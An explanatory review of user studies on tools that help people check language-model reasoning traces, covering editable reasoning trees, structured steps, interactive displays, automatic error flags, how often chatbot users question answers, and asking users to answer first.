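A user who finds a mistake in an ordinary trace has to explain it in a new message and hope the next attempt is better. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that lets users change the reasoning itself. GPT-4o sorts the trace into topics and subtopics, which appear one at a time as boxes in a branching tree. Users can edit, delete, add or regenerate boxes before the model writes its answer. When users point at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the related boxes.

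Hippo also pauses at some boxes to prompt the user for information. With the hospital trace, it could pause at "I'll assume nurses" and prompt the user to specify what the number covers. The user would learn of the assumption without searching for it, if Hippo paused in the right place. An early version paused at every box, and users quickly lost patience.

In a study with 16 people, Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a simpler display that also allowed editing. People reported that Hippo gave them more control, helped them make sense of the reasoning and made them more aware of its assumptions. They also felt more confident in their final decisions. But the researchers designed Hippo for decisions that involve trade-offs and have no single right answer, such as where to go for spring break, so the added confidence doesn't show that people made better decisions.

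*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a similar idea on arithmetic problems, where mistakes can be counted. A prompt instructs the model to write self-contained steps, each with a goal, the facts it relies on and a partial result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on. If users find a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

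In an online experiment, 80 people each checked four solutions by a Llama model, two right and two wrong. One group saw self-contained steps and the other saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| | Ordinary text | Self-contained steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who caught at least one mistake | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |

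The improvements in usefulness and ease of use were statistically significant, but the differences in trust and accuracy were not. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 17 points worse with the new format to 5 points better, so a large benefit to accuracy is unlikely.

The last row suggests that people may have accepted more wrong answers with the new format. Each person saw two wrong answers. Even if all 13 people who caught a mistake had caught both, their group would have rejected only 26 of 74 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of at least 65%. For the group with ordinary text, half the answers were right, so

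accuracy = ½ × (correct acceptance + 1 − false acceptance)

With accuracy at 68%, this group accepted at most about 64% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one. People who saw the self-contained steps therefore accepted wrong answers at least about as often, and probably more often. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The two groups also read different solutions, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

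Schröppel suggests that length canceled out the benefits of the clearer structure. The new format used about three times as many tokens as ordinary text, partly because each step repeats the information it needs and partly because of formatting codes that users don't see. Readers who see the same facts several times may start to skim.

### A display that helped people find errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found the clearest benefit. They used short solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first labeled the facts, steps, formulas and variables in each solution. A second prompt then turned the labeled solution into a web page in one of four formats:

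- Plain text.
- Text that appears one step at a time.
- Lines of simplified computer code that the reader can step through while watching the values change.
- A diagram with boxes for the quantities and lines for the operations that connect them.

The last three formats are interactive. They keep the problem and a list of its key numbers in a side panel and give each quantity its own color. In the bathroom example, the reader could compare every use of 10 or 20 in the solution with the number in the panel.

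The researchers analyzed results from 125 university students, who each reviewed ten solutions in a single format. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistake in converting units.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
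| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked all ten as incorrect without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. A display that only made students more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. Differences in false alarms are also hard to detect, because each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about 31 such judgments per format.

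Locating the wrong step is better evidence of checking, because a student who is only generally suspicious wouldn't know which step to choose. Students located the wrong step significantly more often with each interactive format than with plain text, and the diagram's 19-point advantage is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The evidence that the interactive formats saved time is much weaker. The largest gap was about seven seconds, and no difference between any two formats was statistically significant. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, localization and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is almost certainly a copying error.

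The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the features they share may explain much of the benefit. If a step uses 8 where the side panel lists 10, a reader can notice the mismatch without redoing the calculation. This works only if the panel is right. In a real product, a model that misread the problem might repeat the error in the panel, which would make the mistake look correct.

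The diagram might also work less well for long raw traces. Felder and colleagues dropped a design with boxes and connecting lines after early tests because crossing lines in dense traces made it no better than reading from left to right or top to bottom. Zhou and colleagues tested students on arithmetic they could do themselves, so a diagram may help less with problems the reader can't solve.

### Automatic flags

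A display can also direct attention to particular steps. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool for traces that may have more than a hundred steps. It works as follows:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and labels the role of each one, such as planning, calculating or expressing uncertainty.
2. A model picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim and identifies the earlier sentences that each claim depends on.
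3. For factual claims, the tool searches the web for evidence.
4. For logical steps, it translates the sentences into formulas and uses Z3, a program that solves logical problems, to test whether the conclusion follows.
5. It marks suspect sentences in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

ReasonDiag users can click on a red mark to see the evidence or premises behind it. One mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another user, examining a trace about baseball statistics, noticed that the model introduced a number with words like "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence.

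Sixteen participants gave ReasonDiag an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. But nobody did the same tasks with plain text, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the participants found.

The tool's flags are often wrong. Its designers tested it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labeled. On average it flagged 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags marked actual errors. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt found fewer errors (66%), though a larger share of its flags were right (43%).

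At ReasonDiag's average rates, a trace with ten errors would get about 26 flags, eight on errors and 18 on sound sentences. The other two errors would not be flagged. Checking 26 sentences is still much less work than checking all 90 or so in a typical trace from this test. The designers chose to accept many false alarms, arguing that a missed error is worse than some extra checking. For example, the tool flags a factual claim if it finds no evidence for or against it.

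In some traces, however, the flags were nearly useless. Judging by the percentages for one trace, ReasonDiag flagged at least 127 of its 154 checkable sentences, though only seven contained errors. This happened mainly because the tool wrongly flagged an important early sentence and then flagged the sentences that depended on it. About 44% of all false alarms arose this way. A user can dismiss many of them at once by following the lines back to the early sentence, but only after recognizing that it is sound.

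Even a correct flag doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong, because the people who labeled the traces also counted mistakes that the model later corrected, like the 79.20 in the jacket trace.

The designers measured how often the flags were wrong, but not how users responded to the wrong flags. Readers might believe a false alarm and reject a right answer. They might also assume that every unmarked sentence is sound, which would make the errors the tool misses harder to catch than in a trace with no flags. The evidence behind each flag should help, but may not be enough. In the CORA experiment described earlier, physicians reviewed the documents behind each answer and still relied on some wrong answers.

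Researchers could test whether a flagging tool makes users more careful or leads them to leave the checking to the tool. They could show people the same traces with correct flags, false flags, missing flags and no flags, then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers in each case. A high rating for the tool isn't enough to tell which effect it has.

### How often users check at all

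Participants in most of these studies had to look for errors, whereas chatbot users can continue without checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what users do in real conversations, using 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. Some pairs came from publicly shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share.

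A language model classified users' messages as checking the answer if they asked something like "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", challenging it if they said it was wrong or offered a correction, and accepting it if they carried on without doing either. In 368,644 of the pairs, the AI had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message responded to it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases.

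This figure suggests that users openly question answers often, but far from always. It doesn't measure how many answers they check, because a person who looks up a claim elsewhere, finds that it is right and continues the conversation is counted as accepting it, and a person who reads an answer and leaves isn't in the data. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, since the user is only asking the same system again.

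Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most critical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. Conversations this critical were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that users can spot a program that doesn't run more easily than a weak paragraph.

Some of the records included reasoning text, but the results don't show that this text makes users more critical. Biswas and Lin compared how often users challenged an answer with how often they accepted it, adjusting for factors such as topic, answer length and model. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.50 times as high in records with reasoning text as in those without it in the publicly shared chats, but 0.86 times as high in WildChat. The two collections differ in their users, models and record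 formats, any of which could explain the reversal. The records also don't show whether users opened or read the reasoning.

If many users check a trace only when something looks wrong, a better layout will mostly help those who are already suspicious. Flags might reach more people because users can see a red mark before they decide to read closely. That makes it more important to know how people respond to mistaken flags.

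### Asking users to think first

Another approach is to ask users for their own answer before they see the model's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it interrupts the habit of accepting advice without much thought. Biswas and Lin cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI but takes more effort. That research came before reasoning models, so its participants did not read long raw traces.

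Two experiments covered earlier included a version of this idea. In the hiring experiment, everyone decided before seeing the AI's advice, and people who saw its reasoning still agreed with more wrong advice than people who didn't. Deciding first therefore doesn't fully protect people from persuasive reasoning. But because everyone decided first, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have done worse otherwise.

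In the experiment with law-school problems, only the raw-trace group had to press a button to see the model's final answer. That group also used a different model and read the trace before deciding, so its lower scores don't show the effect of thinking first. A better test would give all participants the same traces and ask only half of them to commit to an answer before reading them.

People who can't solve a problem can't commit to an answer, but they may still be able to write down a test that the right answer must pass. For the jacket problem, the test is that taking 10% off the original price leaves 72 euros. A reader who had written this down could reject 79.20 euros without following the trace, because taking 10% off leaves 71.28.
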